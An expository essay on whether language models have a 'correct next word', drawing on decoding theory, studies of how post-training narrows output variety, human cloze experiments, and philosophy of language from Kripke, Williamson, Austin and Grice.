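If ten people ask about their mushrooms and each gets one reply, the most likely sequence of first words is "Yes" ten times. Its probability is 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000. But that sequence would be strange to see on this forum, where one would expect about five "Yes", two "Probably", two "No" and one "Which".

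Any particular sequence with that mixture has a probability of 1 in 200,000, which makes it nearly 200 times less likely than ten "Yes". But the mixture can occur in 7,560 orders, which together have a probability of almost 4 per cent, about 39 times that of ten "Yes".

Ten "Yes" in a row has a surprisal of 1 bit per word, well below the forum's entropy of 1.76 bits, while a sequence with the expected mixture matches the entropy exactly. In information theory, sequences whose surprisal per word is close to the entropy form the "typical set". *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. All heads is the most likely sequence for any number of tosses, but as the number grows, nearly all the probability goes to sequences with about 70 per cent heads.

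Most sentences in ordinary text also contain a few words that the reader wouldn't have guessed, and these carry much of the information. Greedy decoding leaves these words out, which is why its text is so flat. Aboulalaâ calls this the "likelihood trap" and mentions a method called typical sampling, which favours tokens whose surprisal is close to the entropy rather than the most probable tokens. Wagner and Abend attribute the trap to confusion between the targets they distinguish. Someone who always picks the most likely continuation of a story is treating the story as a question with a best answer.

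The most likely text may also not give the most common answer, because people word the same answer differently. Suppose that on another forum 40 per cent of replies are "Yes", while the other 60 per cent all mean "I can't tell without a photo" but are split evenly among six wordings. Each of those wordings has a probability of 10 per cent, so the most likely text is "Yes", even though most people said they couldn't tell. To find the most common answer, one has to add up the probabilities of all the wordings that mean the same thing.

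The most likely text can still be a good reply. For "What is seven times eight?", the most likely reply is also typical and correct. Problems arise when there are many reasonable continuations, or many ways to word the same one.

### How post-training narrows the replies

Post-trained models usually give less varied replies than base models, as one might expect, since reward training makes some replies more likely and others less likely. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures variety with a "branching factor", the effective number of next tokens, calculated from the entropy as in the table of rewards. Post-training typically reduced this number by a factor of two to five. At the start of a reply the drop could be much larger, from about 12 to 1.2.

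The start of a reply has a disproportionate effect on the rest, because the distribution for each later token depends on the tokens already drawn. A reply that begins with "Which" will go on to ask about the mushroom, while one that begins with "Yes" probably won't.

Rewards may not be the main cause of the lost variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows several lines of models through post-training. Two of them, Think and Instruct, went through fine-tuning on example replies, then training on pairs of better and worse replies (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), then reinforcement learning. Think lost most of its variety during fine-tuning, and Instruct lost most during DPO. A third line, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept at least 71 per cent of the base model's variety on every task, and typically about 94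 per cent.

In the Think models, reinforcement learning even increased the variety of meanings on most tasks. The reward formula shows how this can happen. With β at 3, the effective number of first words on the mushroom forum rises from 3.4 to 3.8, because the reward makes the rare word "Which" more common but not dominant. With β at 0.5, the number falls to 1.3. The same rewards can therefore make replies more or less varied, depending on how strongly training weights them. This may not be what happened in the Think models, but it shows that using rewards doesn't automatically reduce variety.

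Reinforcement learning can also narrow replies, though few people would mind this in a maths answer. On a set of school maths problems, this stage removed 37 per cent of the base model's variety from the Instruct models, as probability became concentrated on the most common correct method.

Narrower replies can also differ in more than wording. The post-trained models' stories became more alike in meaning but still contained logically distinct claims. Wagner and Abend also cite research in which RLHF led models to combine in one answer the relevant information previously spread across separate answers. On the mushroom forum, such a reply might explain that some mushrooms are safe and others deadly, and then ask which one it is. If every asker got that reply, a measure that compares replies with each other would show no variety, although each asker would learn more than from a "Yes", a "No"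 or a "Probably".

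## Whether there is a correct next word

When a friend says "I've handed in my notice", one can answer "Congratulations", "Why?", "When do you leave?" or "About time". Any of these might be a good thing to say, and none of them is the correct reply. The no-correct-word objection to language models starts from cases like this:

1. A prediction needs a right answer to match.
2. Conversation offers many acceptable continuations, with no single right one.
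3. So success at predicting words isn't success at communicating, and a system that learned to predict them can't be doing what speakers do.

The first premise is true of a single guess but not of a probability distribution. The second is mostly true. Only one of the conclusion's two claims is correct.

### How open the next word is

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked someone to guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, including spaces. The person got 89 of 129 characters right. In another test, the person kept guessing each character until they got it right, and their first guess was correct for 79 of 102. Most mistakes came at the start of a word or syllable, where more characters could plausibly come next. In "red carpet", for example, the person missed the "c" and then guessed the rest of the word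 correctly.

Shannon estimated that English has an entropy of roughly one bit per letter. An average word has four and a half letters and a space, so this comes to about 5.5 bits per word, the same uncertainty as choosing among 45 equally likely words. The estimate is very rough. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii's *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* gives Shannon's value as 1.3 bits per letter, which would raise the 45 words to about 140, and points out that it came from a single person.

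Shannon also imagined giving the guesser's identical twin a copy of the passage with a dash for every letter that the first twin had guessed correctly. The second twin would make the same guesses, fill in the dashes and recover the whole text. However well both twins knew English, they could predict only part of the text, and the letters they missed would have to come from the writer.

Later researchers asked people to guess whole words. For *Limits on lexical prediction during reading*, Luke and Christianson (2016) showed 470 people the beginnings of 55 short passages and collected about 40 guesses for each next word. Only 5 per cent of the content words, such as nouns and verbs, were highly predictable. For most words, the most popular guess was not the word in the passage.

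But when Luke and Christianson tracked the eye movements of 84 other people reading the same passages, they found no sign that a word slowed readers down because they had expected a different one. On several measures, people read a word more easily when a different word was the more popular guess. People could also often predict a word's grammar and general meaning even when they couldn't predict the word itself.

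Only some of the openness is therefore a choice between similar words. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues list the most common endings for "Hearing noises from above, the confused man inspected the ..." as "attic", "ceiling", "roof" and "sky". The first three are all parts of a building, but "sky" changes the scene. Cloze answers also leave out words that people would accept but didn't write, because each person gives only one answer. Somebody who wrote "attic" might have been just as happy with "rafters".

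### The trouble with scoring against one word

Engineers often check a model's probabilities with expected calibration error, the average gap between the probability a model assigns to its top-ranked answers and how often those answers are right. If a model assigns these answers a probability of 70 per cent, they should be right 70 per cent of the time.

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, show what goes wrong when there are several good answers. They applied the measure to Luke and Christianson's passages and treated the group of human guessers as if it were a model. With the author's word as the right answer, GPT-2 had an error of 0.02 and the people 0.14, so by this measure a small model from 2019 represents people's uncertainty better than people do.

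The people's error rose to 0.60 when their own most common word was counted as the right answer. On average, only 40 per cent of them gave that word, and the other 60 per cent counted as error.

The objection that there is no correct next word is right in this situation, but it only rules out scoring each prediction against a single correct word. If a weather forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong. Checking it means looking at many such days to see whether it rained on about 70 per cent of them. Similarly, pretraining pushes a model to match how often each word comes next, and the model's distribution can be right or wrong about those frequencies even when no single word is right.

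### Comparing models with forty people

To compare a model's distribution with people's answers, researchers use total variation distance:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(*w*) − q(*w*)|

Here p(*w*) is the share of people who gave the word *w*, and q(*w*) is the model's share. Suppose 50 per cent of people say "attic", 30 per cent "ceiling" and 20 per cent "roof", while a model says "attic" 90 per cent of the time and "ceiling" 10 per cent. The differences are 40, 20 and 20 points. Half their sum is 40 points, or 0.40, which is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the people's. The distance is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they have no words in common.

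Ilia and Aziz measured this distance for three models. In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) repeated the comparison on part of the same material and then tried to make two models match people more closely. Both groups also measured how closely people match each other, by splitting the human answers in two and comparing the halves.

| Compared with people's answers | Ilia and Aziz | Groot and colleagues |
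|---|---|---|
| Other people's answers | 0.42 | 0.443 |
| GPT-2 | 0.64 | 0.607 |
| BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters | 0.61 | |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.76 | |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | | 0.812 |
| Mistral after training on the author's words | | 0.805 |
| Mistral after training on people's favourite words | | 0.563 |
| Mistral after training on all of people's answers | | 0.499 |

Much of the 0.443 is probably chance, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people hardly agree with each other. Each context has about 40 answers, so each half has only about 20. If everyone in two groups of 20 people picked one of the same ten words at random, the distance between the groups' answers would average about 0.37, even though the groups have identical tendencies.

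With 40 people in each group, chance alone would produce about 0.26. Groot and colleagues compared 40 answers from each model with all the human answers, so the models' figures contain less noise than the human figure. The real gap between models and people is probably wider than the table shows.

A program that always gave the word people choose most often would be at a distance of 0.60 from people, since 40 per cent of people give that word on average. GPT-2 does no better, even though it draws on a whole distribution. ChatGPT does worse, so lack of variety can't be its only problem, and it must also have given a lot of words that few people chose. Grouping words by meaning or part of speech didn't remove GPT-2's disadvantage.

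GPT-2 did much better when the context left little choice, such as which preposition follows a verb. Ilia and Aziz suspect that models struggle with open contexts because they rarely see the same context twice in training, let alone with several different continuations. The experiment with Mistral partly supports this. More training on the authors' words, one per context, made almost no difference, while training on all of people's answers brought the distance down to 0.499. But training on only the favourite word achieved most of that improvement without showing the model any variety, so Mistral had to learn which words people prefer as well as how much their answers vary.

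*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) had less trouble with noise, because each of its 3,085 unfinished sentences had at least 100 human answers. It compared these answers with the probabilities of several Pythia base models, the largest of which had 2.8 billion parameters. The correlation for the best model was about 0.49. Words that 75 per cent of people supplied got a probability of only about 25 per cent.

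Part of the shortfall comes from the task. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", a small Pythia model ranks "new" among its five most likely tokens. That is reasonable in running text, which could continue "a new swarm", but people asked to finish the sentence say "hive" or "swarm". Even when Jacobs and Grobol counted only words that people had given, the models mostly gave those words too little probability. Larger models matched people's answers better, but Oh and Linzen report the opposite for reading times.

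### Newer models

Apart from BLOOM and ChatGPT, which are old, these models are tiny by current standards. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) tested 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each prompt eight times. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers to the tree prompt. When the prompt asked for any word at all, 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity".

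Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 of the categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of people's. The comparison is inexact because the people were American students in about 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used the first one each student gave. Naming a tree is also a different task from continuing a sentence. But asking each model repeatedly doesn't explain the difference. When each model had one vote, the most common answer got 75 per cent of the models' votes and 34 per cent of the people's in the 14 categories with full human data.

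Ninety-two per cent of those votes went to answers that at least one person had also given. Each answer was fine by itself, but together they didn't look like the answers of a group of people. Countries were an exception. Two thirds of the students named the United States, where they lived, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and their other answers were spread over Japan, France and Canada. People's answers vary partly because their lives do, and a model has no home country to name first.

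Post-training seems to cause much of the narrowing. Parikh found that in three families of open models, the largest shift towards the common answers came with fine-tuning on example replies, though the base models had often favoured those answers already. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that when an instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters writes its own chat replies, the median entropy of its next token is about 0.03 bits, equivalent to 1.02 equally likely tokens. On ordinary web text it is 2.5 bits, or 5.7 tokens. A chatbot of this kind therefore usually gives one token nearly all the probability, even though there may be no correct next word in a conversation.

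Base models look far better in conversation than the cloze comparisons suggest. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) had models with up to 24 billion parameters write the human user's next turn in real dialogues. They compared these turns with what people had written, using a score that is close to 1 when two collections of text are statistically alike. The larger base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on three sets of dialogues, and their instruction-tuned versions scored much lower.

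This doesn't contradict Ilia and Aziz, because the score pools utterances from about a thousand dialogues, so a model can produce the right overall mixture of questions, thanks and complaints and still give the wrong spread of replies to a particular remark. The narrowing also isn't uniform. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), people's sentence completions were more evenly spread over words than those of GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, but only average in how heavily they relied on a few words.

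The rule for drawing tokens also affects which words a model can produce. Rules that drop unlikely tokens are meant to exclude absurd ones, but they also exclude many words that a writer had a reason to use. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written books, news and encyclopedia articles through five open models to check which tokens such rules would have excluded. Keeping only the ten most likely tokens would have excluded 18 per cent of the writers' choices, and nucleus sampling with a threshold of 90 per cent would have excluded 8 per cent. In a separate test with GPT-2, the excluded tokens were disproportionately from content words.

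In the same figures, the share of human choices that a rule excludes is close to the share of probability it cuts off. So the models' probabilities are about right on average, even if they are often wrong in particular contexts.

### When the word is nearly fixed

The second premise has exceptions. After "Many happy returns of the", nearly everyone would say "day". Anyone who asks for the capital of France wants to hear "Paris", and variety would be a fault. After Groot and colleagues trained Mistral to vary its words as people do, it did worse on factual questions with one right answer, possibly as a result.

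Even a fact rarely determines the next word. "The capital of France is" can continue with "Paris", but also with "lovely in spring" or "where my sister lives". The question "What is the capital of France?" has one right answer, but somebody can phrase it as "It's Paris" or "Paris, of course".

A greeting, by contrast, can be answered in many different words but calls for a particular kind of reply. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, the user of a travel-planning service has a private list of wishes, and the assistant opens by asking how the user is. The human user said they were fine and thanked the assistant, and so did the base model. The instruction-tuned model said it was good and immediately asked for places with outdoor seating that were careful about COVID. No word in that reply is wrong, but hardly anybody answers "How are you?" that way. The instruction-tuned models put about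 three to seven times as many wishes into each turn as people did.

### Whether good predictors can communicate

The first part of the objection's conclusion is that predicting well isn't the same as communicating well. The guessing games in *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* showed that this is true.

Matching the human distribution doesn't make a reply good either. Kang and colleagues discuss a Turing test in which judges took a GPT model for the human 70 per cent of the time. A model can win such a test by always giving the reply that seems most human, even though real people's replies vary and some seem less human. The model's replies as a whole would then differ from people's, but judges would still prefer each one individually.

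Speakers don't aim at the distribution. Suppose a patient says "My doctor has told me to give up ..." and stops. Forty strangers might say "smoking", "drinking", "sugar" and "running" in various proportions, and a model could learn those proportions exactly. But the patient knows what the doctor said, and perhaps only "running" is true, while the other words are acceptable English but false. So an observer can be very uncertain about the next word even when the speaker has almost no choice. Cloze studies and pretraining loss both measure the observer's uncertainty. This is a better criticism of treating prediction as communication than the claim that no next word is correct.

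The objection's last claim, that a system trained to predict words can't be doing what speakers do, doesn't follow. People who learn French at school fill in the gaps in hundreds of sentences, usually with only one accepted answer per gap. Some of them still learn to hold conversations, which have no answer key. Gap-filling may not be enough on its own, and it may teach bad habits, but training on exercises with one right answer doesn't limit the learner to situations that have one.

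### Whether usage decides what is correct

One might defend the idea of a correct next word by defining it as whatever most competent speakers would say. Language models would then learn correctness directly, since they learn from an enormous record of what people say.

The best-known argument against this kind of definition comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which develops an idea that Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein. In Kripke's example, someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 plus 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All their earlier answers fit both operations, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer, and 5 the wrong one, given what they meant by "plus".

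Kripke rejects the natural reply that they were disposed to say 125 all along, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If dispositions determined meaning, someone who regularly forgets to carry would be correctly performing a different operation, and nobody could ever add wrongly. Meaning addition by "plus" has consequences for what a person should say, whereas a disposition determines only what they will say.

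Restricting the definition to competent speakers or ideal conditions doesn't help. If "competent" means "usually gives the right answer", we need to know the right answer before we can tell who is competent. If it only means "grew up speaking the language", competent speakers make plenty of mistakes. Kripke also refuses to define the right sum as the answer that nearly everyone would give. In his solution, people use agreement to check each other, and we count somebody as meaning addition only if their answers agree with ours often enough.

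David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) gives shared usage a larger role. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that nearly everyone in a group follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow as long as the others do, although a different one would have served as well. Driving on the left in Britain is a convention, and so is calling a dog a "dog" in English. "Dog" is the right word only because English speakers use it and rely on each other to do so. Frequency alone doesn't make a behavior a convention. Most people yawn when they are tired, but not because they expect everyone else to.

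Widespread mistakes are a good test of both views. English speakers used to call a single pea a "pease", but people took this for a plural and began to say "pea". The first people to do so were mistaken, but the mistake spread until everyone expected "pea", and now "a pease" would be wrong. Lewis's account explains this easily. Kripke's argument still applies to an individual who gets the word wrong out of habit, but it gives no reason to think that all English speakers are wrong about "pea".

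Suppose most people think Sydney is the capital of Australia. The capital would still be Canberra, even if everyone said "Sydney". Kripke's distinction between what people say and what they should say applies here. Lewis can accept this, because convention determines only what "Sydney is the capital of Australia" means, and whether it is true depends on where the government is.

We can usually tell the two kinds of case apart by how speakers react to new information. Someone who looks up the capital will take back "Sydney", while someone who learns the history of "pease" will go on saying "pea". Whether an answer is correct can also depend on whose usage counts. Parikh reports that 11 per cent of the students named "tomato" first when asked for a vegetable, but it came first in only 0.2 per cent of the models' answers. Cooks would accept "tomato", but botanists class it as a fruit.

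Text frequencies are good evidence of which word is correct for a thing, because majority usage more or less sets that standard. They are only indirect evidence about facts, because repeating a claim doesn't make it true, and the patient can't learn from them what the doctor said.

### When people copy the chatbots

To serve as a standard for chatbots, people's usage must also not come from chatbots. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched 824,634 podcast episodes of mostly unscripted conversation for words that ChatGPT favours when it edits human text, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". To estimate how often people would have used each word without ChatGPT, they combined the frequencies of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

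Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44 per cent more science and technology episodes than this estimate. The rise across podcasts in general was only 9 per cent, which could be due to chance. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts.

People might have picked up these words from articles or from each other, so Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's word choice. The test came only minutes after the game, so it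 doesn't show how long the effect lasts. People also pick up words from human partners in this way.

If a word becomes correct when enough people use it, a chatbot that overuses the word can become more correct without changing, because its users start using the word more. Comparing the chatbot with a record of speech from before November 2022 would avoid this problem, but the record would get more out of date every year.

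People are also selective about which words they pick up from others. The use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts peaked in mid-2024 and then fell to about 15 per cent below the expected level. By then the word had a reputation as a sign of AI writing, and newer OpenAI models were using it less. Yakura and colleagues think speakers began to avoid it because of what it suggested about them. The word's meaning hadn't changed, so using it made a sentence no less true, but it now gave a different impression of the speaker.

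## What makes a reply right or wrong in conversation

A reply in conversation can be wrong even when there is no single right one. Many replies would suit a friend who says "I've handed in my notice", but "My shoes are size nine" is irrelevant, and "I accept your resignation" makes sense only from the friend's employer.

### Possible, feasible, appropriate and done

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky equated a speaker's competence with knowledge of grammar. The anthropologist Dell Hymes replied in "On Communicative Competence" (1972) that speakers need to know much more than this. A child who might come out with any grammatical sentence at any moment, Hymes observed, would probably end up in an institution. Hymes proposed four questions about anything a person might say:

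- Is it possible in the language? "Dog the pond in is" isn't possible in English.
- Is it feasible, given how much people can hold in mind? "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt" obeys the rules of English, but most people can't follow it.
- Is it appropriate to the situation? "Cheers, mate" is easy to say and easy to follow, but it's a poor way to thank a judge.
- Do people actually say it? "I wish you a morning free of incident" is possible, feasible and polite, yet hardly anybody says it.

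Pretraining text is mainly a record of what people actually say, or at least write. It also contains evidence about the other three questions. Most of its sentences are grammatical and easy enough to follow, and an angry answer often comes after a rude remark, so a model can learn something about rudeness. But a sentence's frequency doesn't show why it is common or rare. "Dog the pond in is" is rare because it breaks the rules of English, while "I forgive you for burning down the boathouse" is rare because few people have had reason to say it, though it might be exactly right for someone who has. A common reply can also be a bad one, like the "Yes" that half of the mushroom forum's repliers gave.

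### Truth and the right to say something

Suppose a traveller asks which platform the Leeds train leaves from, and the answer is platform four. The reply "It go from platform four" would get the traveller to the train. Its only fault is that it breaks a rule of standard English, and even that isn't a fault if the speaker is using the traditional dialect of Norfolk, where "it go" is correct.

A guard who has just read the departure board tells a traveller "Platform five". The board is wrong, so the reply is false, although the guard had good reason to believe it. A stranger who has no idea says "Platform four". The guess happens to be true and the traveller catches the train, but the stranger should not have said it so confidently.

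The philosopher Timothy Williamson explains both mistakes with one rule: assert something only if you know it. The guard broke this rule because nobody can know something false, and the stranger broke it because a lucky guess isn't knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* quotes Williamson comparing asserting something without knowing it to giving a command without the authority to do so.

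Williamson's best-known argument for the rule concerns a lottery with, say, a million tickets and one winner. The draw has taken place, but nobody has announced the result. Someone tells a ticket holder "Your ticket didn't win", purely because the odds against it were high. The remark is true, and was almost certain to be, yet the ticket holder can fairly resent it on discovering that the speaker had no inside information. "Your ticket almost certainly didn't win" would have been unkind but acceptable. Selling more tickets wouldn't change this, so it seems that high probability alone never entitles anyone to make a flat assertion.

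Williamson also points out that "How do you know?" is a normal response to an assertion, which suggests that people expect a speaker to know what they assert. And "It's raining and I don't know that it's raining" sounds wrong, even though it could be true of someone in a windowless room. A speaker who knew the whole statement would know that it's raining, which would make the second half false. So nobody can know the whole statement, and by Williamson's rule nobody may assert it.

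Many philosophers find the rule too strict on people like the guard, and think good reasons for a belief are enough even if it turns out to be false. Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, tested this with a story about Bob, who has good grounds for thinking that his colleague Jill owns an American car. In one version he is right, and in the other she has switched to a German car. Among people who read the second version, 80 per cent in the United States, 75 per cent in Germany and 83 per cent in Japan thought Bob should say, if asked, that she drives an American car. Truth made some difference, as nobody in Germany who read the version in which Bob was right objected to the assertion.

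Good reasons made a far larger difference. In a second experiment, Carlos tells a woman at an airport that the flight to Paris leaves from gate 24. When he had found the flight in the departure list, at least 96 per cent of people in each country approved of the claim. When he had only a hunch, 12 per cent approved in the United States, 7 per cent in Germany and 2 per cent in Japan. Kneer concludes that speakers need good reasons but not knowledge. He notes that some earlier American studies found otherwise.

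Williamson answers cases like Bob's by arguing that a speaker can break the rule and still be reasonable. Someone who sees white ground in winter may say that there is snow outside, not knowing that a film crew has covered the ground with foam. On his view, this person breaks the rule but acts reasonably, because they reasonably think they know. People who say that Bob "should" make the claim may likewise mean only that it would be reasonable of him. This defends the rule against such cases, but makes it harder to test by asking people what a speaker should say.

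The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* lists several other philosophers who think the standard for assertion varies with context. Evidence good enough for gossip about a neighbour might be too weak for testimony in court. Williamson would say that the same rule applies to both, but people care less when gossips break it. On either view, the stranger who guessed the platform did something wrong. The philosophers disagree about whether the guard did, but they agree that "Platform five" was false.

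### When the words fail to do anything

Suppose the traveller's ticket is valid only on a later train, and another passenger says "I give you permission to travel on this one." This doesn't give the traveller permission, even though the sentence is grammatical, clear and to the point. It also isn't a false report, because the passenger isn't reporting anything.

In *How To Do Things with Words*, J. L. Austin calls an utterance "performative" if saying it is part of doing something, such as naming a ship, making a bet or getting married. Such utterances can go wrong without being false. Austin gives six conditions for them to succeed, and the table gives an example of how each condition can fail.

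| Condition | Example of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| There is an accepted procedure with a certain effect. | Someone says "I divorce you" where the law recognises no such divorce. | No divorce |
| The people and circumstances are right for it. | Someone announces a bet after the race is over. | No bet |
| Everyone carries it out correctly. | Someone sells "my boat" but owns two and doesn't say which. | No sale |
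| Everyone carries it out completely. | Someone offers a bet and nobody takes it. | No bet |
| People have the thoughts, feelings and intentions that it calls for. | Someone promises to help without intending to. | A promise made in bad faith |
| People act accordingly afterwards. | Someone sincerely promises to help and then doesn't turn up. | A broken promise |

When an attempt to bet or divorce doesn't take effect, Austin calls it a "misfire". He calls an insincere promise an "abuse", since the speaker has still promised. This matters to the person counting on the promised help, because if a promise required a sincere inner act as well as the words, anyone could get out of one by saying they hadn't meant it. A misfire can still have consequences. Someone who is already married and goes through a second wedding commits bigamy, even though the second marriage doesn't take effect.

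Austin suspected that ordinary statements can fail in similar ways. Saying "The present King of France is bald" may be more like trying to leave somebody a house one doesn't own than like making a false statement. A lie resembles an insincere promise. Williamson's comparison with commands fits less well, because a command from someone without authority misfires, whereas the stranger who guessed "Platform four" did make an assertion. If guessing aloud breaks a rule, it is closer to an abuse than to a misfire.

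### Grice's maxims and what speakers imply

The traveller might also hear "It leaves from one of the platforms." This is grammatical and true, and the speaker certainly knows it, but it is useless. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explains what's wrong with such replies by means of a "cooperative principle", which asks speakers to contribute what the conversation requires at that point, given its accepted purpose or direction. More specific maxims fall under four headings:

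- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. "One of the platforms" gives too little.
- Quality: try to say what is true. Don't say what you believe to be false or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant. "The Leeds train has a buffet car" is no help to someone who can't find it.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly. "Its platform number is the square root of sixteen" contains the right information, but working it out takes time the traveller doesn't have.

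The same expectations apply when people do things together without talking. Somebody mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. In both cases, the right amount depends on the purpose. "Somewhere in Yorkshire" is a good answer when a stranger making small talk asks where Leeds is, but not when the person asking is about to drive there.

The maxims also explain how people communicate more than they literally say. In Grice's example, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank. The answer is that he's doing quite well, likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The person who asked can work out what the last part implies:

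1. Literally, the speaker has said only that the friend hasn't been to prison.
2. This seems to have no bearing on how the job is going, but nothing suggests that the speaker has stopped cooperating.
3. The remark would be relevant if the speaker thought that the friend might be dishonest, since a bank offers temptations.
4. The speaker knows that the hearer can work this out, and has done nothing to prevent it.
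5. So the speaker is implying that the friend might be dishonest.

Grice calls this a "conversational implicature". It isn't part of the meaning of the words, so the statement that the friend hasn't been to prison would be true even if he were honest. A speaker can usually cancel an implicature, for example by adding "and I don't mean that he'd steal anything". An implicature can also be indefinite, since the remark might instead mean that the friend's colleagues are treacherous and could get him into trouble. So a remark needn't have a single right interpretation either, but some interpretations are plainly wrong, such as that the friend would like to visit a prison.

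A breach of one maxim can be informative if the hearer can see a reason for it. Suppose two people are planning a trip through France. One wants to visit a friend on the way and asks where the friend lives, and the other says "Somewhere in the South of France". This is too vague for planning a route, but a more precise answer would have required evidence that the speaker lacked. The hearer can conclude that the speaker doesn't know which town it is.

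Grice thought it obvious that people generally follow the maxims, but he hoped to show something stronger, that it is reasonable to follow them because anyone who wants to exchange information or influence other people has an interest in conversations that mostly go this way. Hymes similarly distinguished between what is appropriate and what people do. If the stronger claim is right, "one of the platforms" would be a bad answer even in a town where everyone gave it. Grice was unsure he could prove the claim, partly because that would require a better account of relevance. The maxim "Be relevant" doesn't specify what counts as relevant or how people can legitimately change the subject.

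### Five replies to one question

At ten past four, an office worker whose phone is dead asks a colleague, "Do you know what time it is?" The worker has a train at half past four, and the colleague knows that the station is fifteen minutes away. The table shows scores for five possible replies. In the case where the colleague says "Ten to four", they have read the time from a wall clock that had always been right but stopped twenty minutes ago. In the case where the colleague recites the history of clocks, they are an expert on it.

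| Reply | Grammatical? | True? | Does the speaker know it? | Good reasons for it? | Austin's conditions | Grice's maxims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Met | Too little information |
| "Ten past four" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Met | Met |
| "Ten to four" | Yes | No | No | Yes | Met | Met |
| "Time you left" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Met | Relevant, but doesn't give the time |
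| The history of clocks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Met | Long, irrelevant and doesn't give the time |

"Yes" is the literal answer, but the worker obviously wants to know the time. Stopping at "Yes" would be a mistake, but it is a fine first word, because "Yes, it's ten past four" would be an excellent reply. The standards in the table apply to whole replies, so we often can't call a single word right or wrong until we know what follows it.

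The reply "ten to four" will probably make the worker miss the train, but it doesn't violate Grice's maxims. Under the maxim of Quality, speakers need only try to say what is true, and the colleague did try. To explain what is wrong with the reply, we need either truth itself as the standard or Williamson's rule.

"Time you left" doesn't answer the question, but it may tell the worker what they most need to know. It succeeds as friendly advice but would fail as an order, because colleagues usually don't have the authority to send each other home.

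The correct time is also hard to predict from text. Suppose people ask the time equally often throughout the day and get answers rounded to the nearest five minutes on a twelve-hour clock. There are then 144 equally common answers, and "Ten past four" has a surprisal of about 7.2 bits. Someone who had read every recorded conversation of this kind would still need a clock to answer correctly. Anyone with a clock can tell the correct time at once, though they can still choose between saying "Ten past four" and "Four ten".

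Now suppose a neighbour comes to the door of a noisy party at ten past four in the morning and asks the time. "Ten past four" is still grammatical and true, and the host still knows it, but now it's insolent, because the neighbour can presumably read a clock and is complaining about the noise. A much better reply would be "Sorry, we'll turn it down", which doesn't mention the time.

### How speakers settle it between themselves

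People in a conversation have to find out from each other whether a reply was of the right kind and whether they have understood it, because there is usually no one to score their replies. Sociologists have studied how people do this by using recordings of ordinary talk.

In *Opening up Closings*, Schegloff and Sacks describe "adjacency pairs", such as a question and an answer, two greetings, or an offer and its acceptance or refusal. The person who says the first half of a pair should then stop, and the next speaker should reply with a matching second half. This rule restricts the kind of reply much more than its wording. Someone who offers a guest tea might hear "Lovely", "Not for me" or "I've just had one", and can easily tell which of these are refusals. "Hello" would be a baffling reply to the offer, although it is a good reply to another "Hello".

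When a reply is due, saying nothing can also be a response. Schegloff and Sacks quote a story about a man who was going to visit some professors in San Francisco, who were paying for his room. When he phoned and asked them to reserve a room for his parents as well, there was a deep silence at the other end. He then said his parents would pay for their own. He had taken the silence as a sign of trouble, so he changed the request before anyone could refuse it.

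Each reply also shows how its speaker understood the previous turn. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, explains that someone who answers "How are you?" with "Fine" shows that they thought the other speaker had finished, heard a question about how they were, and didn't take it as an invitation to tell a long story. If the other speaker then says "That's good", they show that "Fine" was the kind of answer they were after.

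Sometimes a reply reveals a misunderstanding. Conversation analysts call the correction of problems in speaking, hearing or understanding "repair". In a manuscript from about 1971, Sacks and Schegloff report that people begin most repairs within three turns. Most often the speaker who caused the problem starts the repair in the same turn. Less often the listener starts it in the next turn, and less often still the original speaker starts it in the turn after that.

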